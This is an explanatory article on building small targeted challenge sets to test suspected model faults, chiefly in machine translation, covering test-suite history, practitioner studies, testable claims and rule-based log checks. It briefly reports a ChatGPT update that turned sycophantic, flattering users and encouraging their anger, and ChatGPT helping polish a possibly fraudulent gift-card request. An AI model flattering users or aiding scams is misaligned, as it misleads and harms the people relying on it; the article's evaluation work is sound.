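# Targeted challenge sets: building small test sets to probe a suspected model failure, and what they can show

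## What a targeted challenge set is and where the practice comes from

A targeted challenge set is a small collection of test cases that developers build to test whether a machine learning model has a particular fault. They choose or write cases that could each expose the fault, run the model on them, and mark each output right or wrong. The practice developed in language processing, especially machine translation, where researchers in the 1980s and 1990s called such a collection a test suite. *ANGLER* (Robertson, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how engineers at Apple decide which model failures to fix, reports other names: "aggressor sets", "golden test sets" and "stress tests".

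### What an average leaves out

Developers normally judge a model by its score on a held-out test set, meaning data that they kept out of training and sampled to resemble it. Because the model has never processed these examples, the score is a reasonable estimate of its average performance on new inputs of the same sort. If inputs of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the test set, and the model gets a fraction $e_k$ of them wrong, its overall error rate is

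$$E = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

A kind of input with a tiny share can therefore have a terrible error rate and hardly move the total.

In a hypothetical case, the developers of an English-to-Spanish translator suspect that it sometimes changes numbers, so that an invoice for 1,450 euros becomes one for 1,540. If this fault affects one sentence in 500, a held-out set of 3,000 sentences would contain about six such errors, which would lower the translator's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. That drop is smaller than the chance variation from sampling the test sentences, since the standard error for a system that gets 90% of 3,000 sentences right is about half a percentage point. Even a developer who read all 3,000 outputs and found the six errors would have too few to tell whether the problem was with decimals, dates or long figures.

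Held-out data's resemblance to training data is a weakness as well as a strength. Held-out data tends to share the training data's biases, so what is missing from one is often missing from the other. It can also differ a good deal from what users type, as Robertson and colleagues point out.

Translations are also hard to score. Most sentences have several good translations, and professional translators are expensive, so developers rely on automatic scores that compare the output with a human reference translation. BLEU, for many years the standard score, measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ChrF compares short sequences of characters instead, and also measures how many of the reference's sequences occur in the output. Both scores reward overlap, which a wrong digit reduces only slightly.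 In a 20-word sentence, it changes one word and at most four of the 17 four-word sequences, about as much as a harmless synonym would. The invented translator's fault therefore has little effect on the average score, or even on the score of the sentence where it occurs.

### The definition and its neighbours

A challenge set consists almost entirely of inputs on which developers expect a model to have trouble. Ordinary test sets, by contrast, reflect how often each phenomenon occurs in natural data, according to *Challenge Test Sets for MT Evaluation* (Popović and Castilho, 2019). A challenge set for the invented translator might contain 100 English sentences, each with a number in it. If the translator changed the number in 30 of them, that 30% failure rate would be strong evidence that the fault exists. It would not show how often users encounter the fault, because developers rather than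 users chose the sentences.

Three other kinds of test are easy to confuse with a targeted challenge set. Many groups use a public benchmark to compare their models on a whole task, such as translating news. A regression set contains cases the model should already pass, and developers rerun it after each change to catch new failures. In open-ended adversarial testing, people start with no particular fault in mind and try to make a model fail in any way they can.

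The regression set is the kind of test set closest to a challenge set, since a challenge set often becomes one once the fault is fixed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the problem that regression sets guard against, which is that teams without good tests catch problems only after release, where fixing one failure creates others. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) likewise kept easy cases alongside hard ones in *ACES*, a collection for testing metrics that score translations automatically, so that developers would notice if a metric got worse at detecting errors considered solved.

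Researchers use "challenge set" more loosely than working engineers do. ACES, for example, has 36,476 examples covering 68 phenomena, so it is neither small nor aimed at one fault. The 2018 survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* found that hand-built sets typically had hundreds of examples, while program-generated sets had from several thousand to more than a million. The larger collections are best treated as many targeted sets combined, and the reasoning about any one fault is the same as for a small set.

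### Test suites

*Evaluation of MT software and methods* (King, 1993) defines a test suite as a carefully constructed set of inputs, each of which typically probes how a system handles one specific phenomenon. Its example, "John gives Mary a book", tests whether a system can handle verbs that take two objects. The nouns are deliberately plain, so if the system fails, the verb is the likely cause.

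Amrhein and colleagues trace the first challenge sets to King and Falkedal (1990), in *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*. The general idea is a little older. In 1987, Hewlett-Packard researchers presented a suite of English sentences that Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1994), in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing*, called perhaps the best known of its day. King and Falkedal worked out what translation in particular required. Most existing suites dealt with a single language, but they argued that a translation system also needs "bilingual" suites, in which each item contains a known problem between two languages. For example, English "John likes Mary" becomes French "Mary plaît à John", with the two names swapped, so a system that translates word by word will reverse who likes whom. For testing one language at a time, they wanted sentences with no translation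 problems, so that no irrelevant difficulty could cause a failure. They also held that developers should choose inputs with the help of real texts, according to Ahrenberg, in *A Challenge Set for English-Swedish Machine Translation*.

Two difficulties with test suites were already clear in the 1990s. Balkan and colleagues saw that nobody can write down the one correct translation of a test sentence, which made grading subjective and hard to automate. Constructed sentences may also test things that never happen in real life, and Balkan (1994), in *Test Suites*, argued that every suite needs weights relating its items to how often the phenomenon occurs in some type of text. The Hewlett-Packard suite had only a rough version of this, the labels "core" and "periphery". For these reasons, Balkan and colleagues treated suites and collections of natural text as complementary, since suites were good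 for diagnosing what was wrong with a system and natural text was good for deciding whether it was adequate to somebody's needs.

Then the method largely dropped out of use for about two decades. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* tentatively attributes this to the rise of large-scale automatic scoring for statistical translation systems. Cost probably contributed too, since King had called test suites difficult and expensive to construct, and a BLEU score costs almost nothing once the reference translations exist.

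### The 2017 study

*A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) did much to revive the practice in translation. Neural networks were then replacing phrase-based systems, which assemble a translation from a large table of stored phrase pairs. The neural systems scored better, but their workings were opaque, and it was hard to tell which of the older systems' weaknesses remained.

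The three researchers wrote 108 short English sentences for translation into French. Each contains one construction whose closest French equivalent has a different structure. They sorted the sentences into 26 types of grammatical difficulty and aimed for at least three per type, though one type of idiom has only two. To avoid rare vocabulary, they used words that occurred at least 100 times in their training data, with two exceptions. One was the made-up verb "guitared", which they included deliberately.

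Each sentence came with a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the French verb agreed with its subject. Three bilingual native speakers of French answered that question and ignored every other mistake. If a system's rephrasing avoided the difficulty, they abstained. They saw all four outputs for a sentence together, in random order and without the systems' names. Asking a single question avoids the old grading problem because nobody has to define a correct translation, only one feature that it must have. All three judges agreed on 89% of the outputs. Agreement was lower when Ahrenberg and four other Swedish speakers, who had been given very little instruction, tried a similar exercise on 20 sentences. All five gave the same answer on only nine.

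The researchers built three of the four systems themselves. The first phrase-based system and the neural system were trained on the same 12.1 million lines of parallel English and French text. The second phrase-based system also had a language model (a component that scores how natural a sentence is) built from extra French text. The fourth system was Google's public translator as of December 2016, a much larger neural system trained on far more data.

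| | Phrase-based 1 | Phrase-based 2 | Neural | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms, such as agreement | 16% | 16% | 72% | 65% |
| Demands of particular words | 42% | 46% | 52% | 62% |
| Sentence structure | 33% | 33% | 40% | 75% |
| All 108 sentences | 31% | 32% | 53% | 68% |
| BLEU on a standard test set | 34.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | not measured |

The main result is in the last two rows. Between the two phrase-based systems, BLEU rose by 2.3 points, but success on the challenge set rose by only one percentage point, or about one sentence. Between the second phrase-based system and the neural one, BLEU rose by only 0.4 points, but success rose by 21 percentage points. Judged by BLEU alone, the extra French text would seem a much bigger improvement than the neural network. Extra French text probably helps a system choose wording that French writers use, which raises BLEU, without helping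 it reorganise a sentence.

The 21 points partly reflect how Isabelle and colleagues chose their examples. They drew in part on long knowledge of what phrase-based systems do badly, so the set was harder on those systems than a neutral choice would have been. The finding that BLEU tracks challenge-set success poorly rests on only two comparisons, because there are BLEU scores for just three systems. Those comparisons do show that the two measures can diverge widely, which is enough to support the argument for challenge sets.

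The breakdown by type is more useful to a developer than the total score. Google's system handled all six sentences in which English leaves a preposition at the end of a clause ("the girl whom he was dancing with"), which French doesn't allow, while the other systems handled none. Every system failed all three sentences with "miss", which French expresses by swapping the two people, as in the "like" example of the 1990s. On common idioms, the first phrase-based system got half right and the researchers' neural system got none, so the newer technology was worse in this respect. Other failures were inconsistent. Google's system correctly translated sentences like "I brushed my teeth" in the first and third person but not in the second. With three sentences per type, however, a single sentence changes the score by 33 points, so these scores can help a developer decide where to look next but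 are too coarse to use as measurements.

Isabelle and colleagues did not offer the set as a replacement for ordinary testing. They wrote that random samples of real text are still needed to predict performance on new text. Their 68% for Google's system applies only to 108 hard sentences, and it would be badly wrong to conclude that the system failed on a third of everything people gave it.

### After 2017

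A successor, *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* (Isabelle and Kuhn, 2018), followed within a year. Isabelle and Kuhn had to start largely afresh because difficulties depend on the direction of translation. Translating "know" into French requires a choice between *savoir* and *connaître*, but both become "know" in English. They wrote 506 sentences and tested Google Translate and its competitor DeepL on them in October 2017 and again in January 2018. Google's success rate rose from 63.6% to 66.2% and DeepL's from 76.5% to 77.5%. Although DeepL improved overall, its success rate on word forms fell from 76.7% to 72.1%, a drop of two sentences in a group of 43. Isabelle and Kuhn did all the judging themselves, which they admitted was not ideal, and published their judgments for others to check.

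Translation systems have improved greatly since then, but the case for challenge sets has, if anything, become stronger. In the 2025 evaluation described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Yet six specialised test suites showed that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard input, complex language, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, grammatical gender. The organisers also deliberately made the main benchmark harder. For news, speech and social media, they used a model to predict translation difficulty from the source text alone and kept the documents it rated hardest. This makes the benchmark more like a challenge set, but the documents are selected for general difficulty, so a developer worried about how a system translates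 numbers would still have to find passages that contain them.

The conference behind that evaluation ran its test-suite track for the eighth consecutive year in 2026. In its call for contributions, WMT (2026) warned that a fluent translation surrounded by seemingly perfect text can still be seriously misleading, and that such flaws become "hidden in the average". Its rules explicitly allowed contributors for the first time to use large language models to write and grade their suites, so the expense that King complained of in 1993 is falling.

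Product teams have somewhat different needs from linguists, who may be content to learn that a system cannot handle a construction. The engineers whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed have more faults than they have time to fix, and they build small targeted sets to estimate an error's nature, scope and impact on users. For the invented translator, the nature of the failure is what goes wrong and under which conditions, perhaps only with numbers that contain a decimal comma, or only in long sentences. Its scope is how far it extends, including its prevalence, the share of all real requests on which it occurs. Its impact depends on prevalence and severity, the harm that one occurrence does to the person relying on the translation. A wrong dose on a medicine label, which could put someone in hospital, is more severe than a wrong house number in a chat between friends, which leads to a short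 walk.

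## From a suspicion to a claim that can be tested

A challenge set starts with a suspicion that a model has a particular fault. To learn where such suspicions come from, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 machine learning practitioners at Apple. The researchers had been working with one of Apple's translation teams, which mostly investigated individual bug reports, biases that academics had written about, and random samples of user requests. They wanted to know what people who built other kinds of models did.

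The participants were four engineers, three data scientists, three research scientists, two managers and a robustness analyst. Seven worked on images and only one mainly on language. Robertson and colleagues found them through internal mailing lists and personal referrals, and interviewed each for 30 to 45 minutes. One researcher labelled passages by theme in three rounds, merging labels as they went. A second researcher tried the labels on two interviews. After the two researchers settled their disagreements, each coded half of the transcripts.

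### Three sources of suspicion

Six of the 13 had found possible faults by watching people try a product or from user complaints. One data scientist showed an app to other people and discovered that its image classifier put pictures containing hands into one category, often wrongly. Hands happened to be correlated with that category in the training data, so the model had learned to treat a hand as a sign of it. The test data had the same correlation, so the usual tests had not revealed the fault.

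Most errors go unreported because reporting them takes effort, although some products collect a signal automatically, as when a phone user rejects a suggested word. Even experienced AI researchers have trouble working out where to send a report, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for better reporting channels. Translation errors are especially likely to go unreported, because someone who needs a Spanish translation often can't read Spanish and won't notice the mistake.

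Five participants brainstormed with people who had specialist knowledge. One of them, who worked on gesture recognition, knew which inputs would probably be difficult for the model, and asked designers and accessibility experts which of those mattered in real use. Others relied on long experience with similar models, or on research papers, the press and social media. Brainstorming suggests types of failure, but somebody still has to find inputs on which the model fails. The lists also go out of date. A manager pointed out that the obvious offensive words are easy to list, but slang changes, and world events can make a harmless phrase offensive.

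The third source was a comparison between the training data and what users send. Practitioners call the match between them "coverage", and they expect failures where it is poor. One data scientist described building a training set with balanced categories, then finding that almost 90% of real traffic fell into one of them. Such comparisons can reveal weaknesses that nobody has reported or imagined, but a gap in coverage is only a reason to test the model there, because it may handle unfamiliar inputs well. ANGLER, the tool that Robertson and colleagues went on to build, partly automates the search. It uses simple rules to flag suspicious outputs and a score to identify topics that are rare in the training data.

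These findings come from a small group of people at one company describing their own work. Robertson and colleagues also deliberately recruited people whose models were part of user-facing products, so these participants would be expected to talk a lot about users. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners use all three sources, but we can't use them to judge how common each one is elsewhere or which finds the most serious faults.

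### How teams find failures in language-model products

Many developers now build products by writing instructions, called a prompt, for an existing language model. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who do this for products such as banking chatbots and call-centre summaries. Early releases were often extended trials in which colleagues, testers and the first users ran into cases nobody had anticipated. The teams' test cases were often just a list in a shared document. On one team, three developers held sessions of an hour or two, typed in roughly 100 queries altogether, and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) defend such "vibe checks" as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models. These checks are a quick way to spot a possible failure, but they probably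 can't confirm it or rule it out unless somebody keeps the queries and writes down what counted as a good answer.

*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) reports similar findings from interviews with 26 people at Microsoft, ten of whom brought up bugs that had reached production. Every team interviewed released new features to a small group first, and one learned from its earliest release that the feature was "pretty buggy". Few users click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and privacy rules often forbid developers to read the conversations, a problem the interviewees called "no-eyes debugging". Some teams therefore counted indirect signs of trouble, such as how often the model apologised. In a survey for the same study, about three-quarters of respondents reported manual work on evaluation. But the survey was emailed to 12,878 people and received 332 responses,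 only 182 of them about language models, so the interviews are probably the better evidence.

Developers who can read real conversations can search for faults more methodically. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends starting with about 100 varied traces, each the complete record of one user's session. A person reads at least the first 30 and writes free-form notes on anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. An AI agent then searches the rest for similar problems, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar keep the agent out of the first pass because its guesses could bias the reader, who might then miss failures that only someone familiar with the product would recognise. The review continues past 100 traces as long as new ones reveal new kinds of failure or change the description of old ones.

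*AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar's longer guide, recommends noting the first failure when a session goes wrong in several places, since later ones may follow from it. The notes should describe problems and leave causes for later. The team then groups similar notes and counts the notes in each group. Husain and Shankar base this advice on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and they call it "sharp opinions" about what usually works, so the numbers 30 and 100 are rules of thumb.

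A hundred traces will turn up common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If the invented translator changes a number in one request out of 500, the chance that 100 randomly chosen requests include at least one such error is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{499}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 0.18$$

The chance is about 6% for the first 30 traces. Choosing varied traces may raise it a little, but a developer would most likely read all 100 and never suspect the fault.

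Rare failures call for a search that concentrates on conversations likely to contain them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The search included only conversations whose users' settings allowed it. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had caused the change, and grouped the problems they found. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows. The mistake was not evident from the code itself and became apparent only when the user ran it and complained.

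Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That difference is useful when there are millions of conversations to search, but Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, so it is unclear what share of flagged conversations contain a real problem. Distressed messages also don't always reflect the user's own mood. The models flagged one conversation because it contained such messages, but the user had written them to persuade somebody else to send a gift card, possibly as a scam. ChatGPT had helped to polish the request, so there was a real problem, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The method would also do little to find the invented translator's errors, since users who haven't noticed a wrong number have no reason to be upset.

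Developers can also ask a language model to brainstorm test inputs. Lee and Kahng tested this on software that moderates posts and reviews, using four simulated users, each with a fixed policy on what to allow. When they asked the model for typical inputs, only 3% exposed a wrong decision. Asking for inputs that would make the software fail raised this to 50%, and their own method, which looks for cases that the current instructions leave unclear, reached 64%. The exact percentages may differ for real users, whose policies are less tidy, but the gap between 3% and the other two is large.

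### One-off or systematic?

Suppose a user of the invented translator reports that "$1,100" in an English message came out as 100 dollars in Spanish. Robertson and colleagues mention this kind of change among the errors that a translation team at Apple looked for. Any machine learning model makes some isolated mistakes, so the practitioners whom the researchers interviewed begin by asking whether an error like this is a one-off or a systematic problem. One manager described the usual way to find out as "collecting more similar data and testing the model behavior".

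Before collecting anything, the developers should check that they can reproduce the error. The model may not be responsible for it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and found that the main reliability problems came from the surrounding software, its configuration and the way people had deployed it. Users of a finished app have less to configure, but the app could still have cut off part of the message before the model received it. Sending the original sentence straight to the model would show whether the model itself makes the error.

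They should also send it more than once, because many models give different outputs for the same input. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of AI agents for software engineering. Eighteen lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. One complained that running the same system twice gave different scores, and that it was unclear whether randomness or a design flaw had caused a failure. If the invented translator turns $1,100 into 100 dollars in two runs out of ten, the fault is real, but testing each sentence only once would often miss it. The developers should also note the model's version, since Lyu and colleagues found that a provider's update can change a product's behaviour even when the product's developers have changed nothing.

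Failing to reproduce an error does not prove that it was a one-off. In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, began complaining that it had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problem. There turned out to be three problems, which affected different users at different times. One was a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who opened a new session and started typing would never have triggered it. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

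Nobody knows at the outset what "similar" should mean. A research scientist at Apple worked on a model that seemed to fail depending on the length of a person's beard, but the dataset's labels recorded only whether there was a beard. Searching for more bearded faces would have turned up both failures and successes, and the failure might have looked random. In the $1,100 example, the relevant similarity could be the comma, the dollar sign, the size of the amount or something else in the sentence.

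Lee and Kahng's tool offers a quick first check they call neighbourhood probing. The user marks an output as wrong and explains why, and a language model writes three new inputs that keep the suspected trigger but change the context. In their example, a banking chatbot refuses a question about credit scores because it also mentions job applications. The new questions might mention credit scores alongside other events in a person's life. If the chatbot mishandles all three, the explanation probably applies broadly. Three correct answers are much weaker evidence, because a model that fails on one in five such inputs will still get all three right about half the time.

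For the invented translator, the developers might write a dozen sentences with different amounts and contexts. If the translator gets three of them wrong, that is enough to rule out a freak error and justify a proper test.

### Writing the claim down

A team can fail to act on a good suspicion if it leaves the suspicion vague. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had been discussing this risk for some time, and that some expert testers thought the new model "felt" slightly off. But the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its existing tests and a small trial with users looked good, so it released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. If someone had turned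 the unease into a testable claim, such as that the new model agreed with mistaken users more often than the old one did, the company could have measured the difference and weighed it against its other results.

A usable claim specifies the type of input, the wrong behaviour, the expected behaviour, and the result that would count against it. Teams often neglect the expected behaviour. One of Nahar and colleagues' interviewees said the hardest question had been "What is a bug?" and that the team had argued about it many times. Specifying what would count against the claim stops developers from treating every result as confirmation. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, built both requirements into an automated system for diagnosing model failures. It writes each hypothesis as a "contract" that contains the claim, a rule for selecting the cases it covers, the direction of the expected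 effect, the statistical test with a minimum effect, and the grade of evidence required. The system fixes the contract before running the test, then returns a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

The developers of the invented translator could write a simpler version:

| Part of the claim | Invented translator |
|---|---|
| Input | English sentences with a dollar amount of 1,000 or more, in digits with a comma |
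| Wrong behaviour | The Spanish gives a different amount |
| Expected behaviour | The Spanish gives the same amount in dollars, in figures or words and in any normal format |
| Result that supports the claim | 5 or more wrong amounts in 100 new sentences |
| Result that counts against it | 0 or 1 wrong amounts |
| Inconclusive result | 2 to 4 wrong amounts |

The wrong behaviour is deliberately broad. The translator seems to have dropped the digits before the comma in $1,100, but a definition limited to that error would rest on a guess about the mechanism, and a translation that turned $1,450 into $1,540 would pass. The expected behaviour has to allow for different number formats because some Spanish-speaking countries write 1.100 where others write 1,100, and neither is an error.

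The thresholds reflect a decision that the fault is worth pursuing if it affects at least 5% of such sentences. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no more than one error in 100 sentences would be

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.04$$

So a result that low would be good evidence that the fault is rarer than 5%, but not that the user's report was false. If the true rate were only 1%, five or more errors would turn up by chance about once in 300 tests. Another team might choose different thresholds, and should probably choose much stricter ones for medicine doses. It needs to choose them before it sees the results, because afterwards almost any number can seem close to what it expected.

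The 100 sentences must also be new. The developers based the claim on the reported sentence and their dozen trials, so including those would bias the result in the claim's favour. Liu and colleagues' system could be stronger here, because by default it tests a hypothesis on the same cases that suggested it, and keeping a separate set of unseen cases is optional.

Open-ended reading of examples comes first, and the claim is then fixed before the test. This order is consistent with Husain and Shankar's warning against writing detailed criteria before reading any examples. Reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook whatever is not on it, and people often change their minds about what a good output is once they see some. The developers of the invented translator may still change their minds halfway through the test. They might decide, for example, that "about a thousand dollars" is an acceptable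 translation of $1,100 in a casual chat. They can then rewrite the claim, but they will need another 100 sentences to test it on.

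## Collecting cases from user logs with rule-based checks

A developer who makes up 100 test sentences for a translation model will probably write what they imagine people translate. Real requests are in the usage log, which records what users sent to the deployed model and what it returned. Logs are usually far too long to read, so developers search them with rule-based checks, which are short programs that test whether an output has some required property. Many teams call these checks unit tests, a term from software engineering.

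### From a rule to a challenge set

The developers start with a property that every correct output must have. For the invented translator, they might require every number in the English to appear in the Spanish. They write this rule as code, normally with regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text of a certain form, such as a run of digits. The program extracts the numbers from each request in the log and from its translation, then compares them. Any pair that breaks the rule goes into the challenge set.

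Robertson and colleagues built some of ANGLER's challenge sets this way, extending a group of checks that an Apple translation team already used. They illustrate six rules for English-to-Spanish translation:

| Rule | English | Spanish that passes | Spanish that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same emoji | "You're from Germany", with an emoji | Has the same emoji | Lacks that emoji |
| Same web address | An address containing "sigchi" | Address unchanged | "sigchi" becomes "chi" |
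| No new profanity | "You painted eggs." | "Pintaste huevos." | "Pintaste cojones." (a vulgar word for testicles) |
| Exclamation stays an exclamation | "Please sit down!" | "¡Por favor siéntate!" | "Por favor siéntate" |
| Question stays a question | "Will I have a scar?" | "¿Tendré una cicatriz?" | "Tendré una cicatriz?" |
| Same numeral | "It was in 2015." | "Fue en 2015." | "Fue en 2051." |

Each check produces its own challenge set, so a developer can review number mismatches separately from missing question marks. Some rules depend on the language. For example, Spanish questions need an opening question mark as well as a closing one, but Chinese questions need only the closing one.

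None of these checks needs a reference translation, so they suit logs, where nobody has written correct translations of users' requests. Five compare the output with the input, and the profanity check compares both with lists of offensive words. Someone who knows no Spanish can also see that 2015 has become 2051. Robertson and colleagues also ran the checks on training data, which did have human translations, so ANGLER could show a ChrF score for that part of each set.

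The checks also take little enough computation to run on the large amounts of text needed to find rare errors. *SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) applied seven checks to 100,000 English sentences that commercial systems had translated into German in January 2021. The checks flagged 318 errors in Google's translations, 54 in Amazon's and 25 in Microsoft's.

### False alarms and misses

A rule-based check can flag a correct output that breaks the rule. For example, a check that compares digits would flag "dos sillas" as a translation of "2 chairs". It can also miss an error, either because the wrong output satisfies the rule or because the rule never applies. If a user writes "eleven hundred dollars", the same check has no digits to compare. Robertson and colleagues say that their sets contain perfect translations and that other errors in the data escaped every check.

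Numbers cause many false alarms because a good translator often has to change how they look. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, notes that the English 123,456 becomes 123.456 in German, and 5:30 PM becomes 17:30 Uhr. Kaye therefore scored the value and the format separately. The program that read the dates had to accept both British and American order, since 3/7 can mean 3 July or March 7, so a translation that swapped the day and the month could probably pass.

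Allowances of this kind prevent some false alarms, but they often make the check miss real errors. A check that ignores commas and points will accept 1.100 as a translation of 1,100, but it will also accept 2,470 as a translation of 24.70, which *SALTED* lists as an example of a serious error. An error can also leave every number intact. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that translated "five out of six unsafe signals" into Chinese as six out of five.

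False alarms can make a model look much worse than it is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checking, reports an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. The checkers had usually rejected these correct answers because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Anthropic describes a test that penalised the answer "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults in the test and gave the model a less restrictive setup, its score rose from 42% to 95%.

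A check can raise false alarms and find real errors in the same run. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five language models arithmetic problems with the quantities written in different ways. The models seemed to do terribly on scientific notation, mostly because the checking program could not read answers such as 8.23 × 10³. After Atta-Duncan corrected for format, one model got 98.8% of those problems right, but another, Mistral Small 4, still made 265 real errors, each wrong by an exact power of ten.

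### Tightening a rule

Reading the cases a check flags can show how to improve it. Raunak and colleagues did this with a check for mistranslated units of measurement. They listed the acceptable German translations of each English unit, and the check flagged any output that contained none of them. They ran it on a million translated sentences and had people examine 100 flagged cases, of which 72 were real errors. Many of the false alarms were idioms such as "missed by a mile", where a good German translation need not mention miles. When they limited the check to units that followed a number, 94 of 100 flagged cases were real errors. After they also added missing translations to the list, such as *Morgen* for "acres", all 100 flagged cases were real errors.

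Checks that perform perfectly on the data used to tune them may still make errors on new data. When Raunak and colleagues tried their checks on new sentences and a different translation system, the number check flagged 67 cases, five of them wrongly. It already allowed for changes in separators, date order and clock format, and for numbers written as words, but it misread unusual fractions such as "1.1/2 hours". The other six checks raised no false alarms.

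A narrow rule like this is precise but misses more errors. Raunak and colleagues accepted this because they wanted counts they could trust without reading every case. A team that is still learning what a failure looks like may prefer a looser rule, which gives readers more false alarms to review but shows them errors that a narrow rule would miss. The choice of rule can greatly change the number of flagged cases. *PharmMT* (2022), a study of software that simplifies prescription directions, compared two ways of checking that the numbers still matched. The check with the stricter definition of a match flagged 17.33% of cases, and the other flagged 5.98%.

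Other remedies take more work or money. Tang and colleagues listed every acceptable form of each number, including seven Chinese versions of "2.82 billion". That is practical for a fixed test set but not for a log of 100,000 new requests. *IFMTBench* (2026), a test of whether translators follow instructions, uses a regular expression to check for required terms, then uses a language model to recheck the outputs that fail. This avoids penalizing translations that correctly use a plural or another grammatical form of a term. It doesn't catch errors that the regular expression missed, because the language model rechecks only the outputs that failed.

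### Which failures suit a rule

Rules work best when the output should copy something exactly. *Do Not Change Me* (Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek, 2025) tested eight translation systems on nine kinds of such items, including web addresses, emoji, email addresses and phone numbers. It left out dates and ordinary numbers because their correct format varies by language. Five of the eight systems copied the emoji correctly less than 5.5% of the time, while Google Translate did so 98.6% of the time.

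Whether a number should stay unchanged depends on its use. An amount of money may need new separators, but Tang and colleagues point out that an employee number should not gain commas as if it were a quantity. A team that wants to check both kinds of number would need a separate rule for each.

Punctuation rules can catch missing marks but reveal little about meaning, and they don't apply when a user types "where is the station" without a question mark. Profanity rules depend on their word lists. *Coger* is an everyday word for "take" in Spain but vulgar in Mexico, so a list made for Mexican users would flag harmless sentences about taking the bus in Madrid.

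Developers of language-model products use the same method and often call the checks "assertions". *PROMPTEVALS* (2025), a collection of such checks, gives the example of a program that counts sentences when the instructions ask for a three-sentence summary. Prompts can also provide ideas for rules, because developers who notice a fault often add an instruction against it, and the model's output may still contain the fault. *SPADE* (2024) looked for such ideas in the prompt edit histories of 19 language-model products.

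Structured output is especially easy to check. Many products ask a model for JSON, a text format that other software can read. A missing bracket can make the whole reply unusable, but a standard program called a parser will detect it. *IFMTBench* also compares the structure of the translated file with that of the original, which catches a valid file that has lost a field. Neither check would detect an incorrect price if the file's structure were intact.

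A check can examine the instructions a model sends to other software. In Anthropic's example, a customer-service agent must verify a customer's identity and may refund no more than $100. A program can easily find a refund request for $1,000, but it would also need the order record to catch a $90 refund on a $60 order. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect.

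### Preparing the log

Logs contain private messages, so developers need permission to use them. At Apple, the translation logs came only from users who had opted in, and Robertson and colleagues needed special permissions and security measures to see them. They could not publish examples from these logs, so they demonstrated ANGLER with public data. They advise other researchers to get users' consent, pay users where appropriate, and remove identifying details before anyone views the logs.

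Removing those details is difficult, particularly when the study is about numbers. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 tutoring sessions that a company had redacted with Presidio, a widely used tool. Of the 4,648 redacted messages, 65% had at least one unnecessary redaction. For example, Presidio mistook parts of sums for phone numbers and driving licences. It also missed 159 names, and it can recognise "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia". The researchers could not see the original text, so these figures come from a language model's judgements, which they checked and refined on a sample.

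If such a tool removed "1,100" from an English request but left the number in the Spanish, the invented translator's number check would raise a false alarm, and removing both numbers could hide a real error. It is therefore better to run the check on the original text inside a restricted system, then redact the flagged cases before people read them. Even a redacted case can identify somebody if the story is unusual. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of AI conversations, recommends also limiting who can see the data and how much they keep, because redaction alone is not enough. Developers who aren't allowed to read the log can still have a program count the failures, and they can write their own sentences with the same features.

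Logs also contain a lot of repetition. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) removed near-duplicates from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which reduced it from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026) warns that looking for identical text is not enough, since a log may contain translations of the same message or several snapshots of one conversation. When the check is for wrong numbers, removing near-duplicates could discard a failure. "Your bill is $1,100" and "Your bill is $1,450" are near-duplicates, but the translator might get only one of them wrong. The developers could keep a few examples of each repeated message and record how many there were, because they will need the count to estimate frequency.

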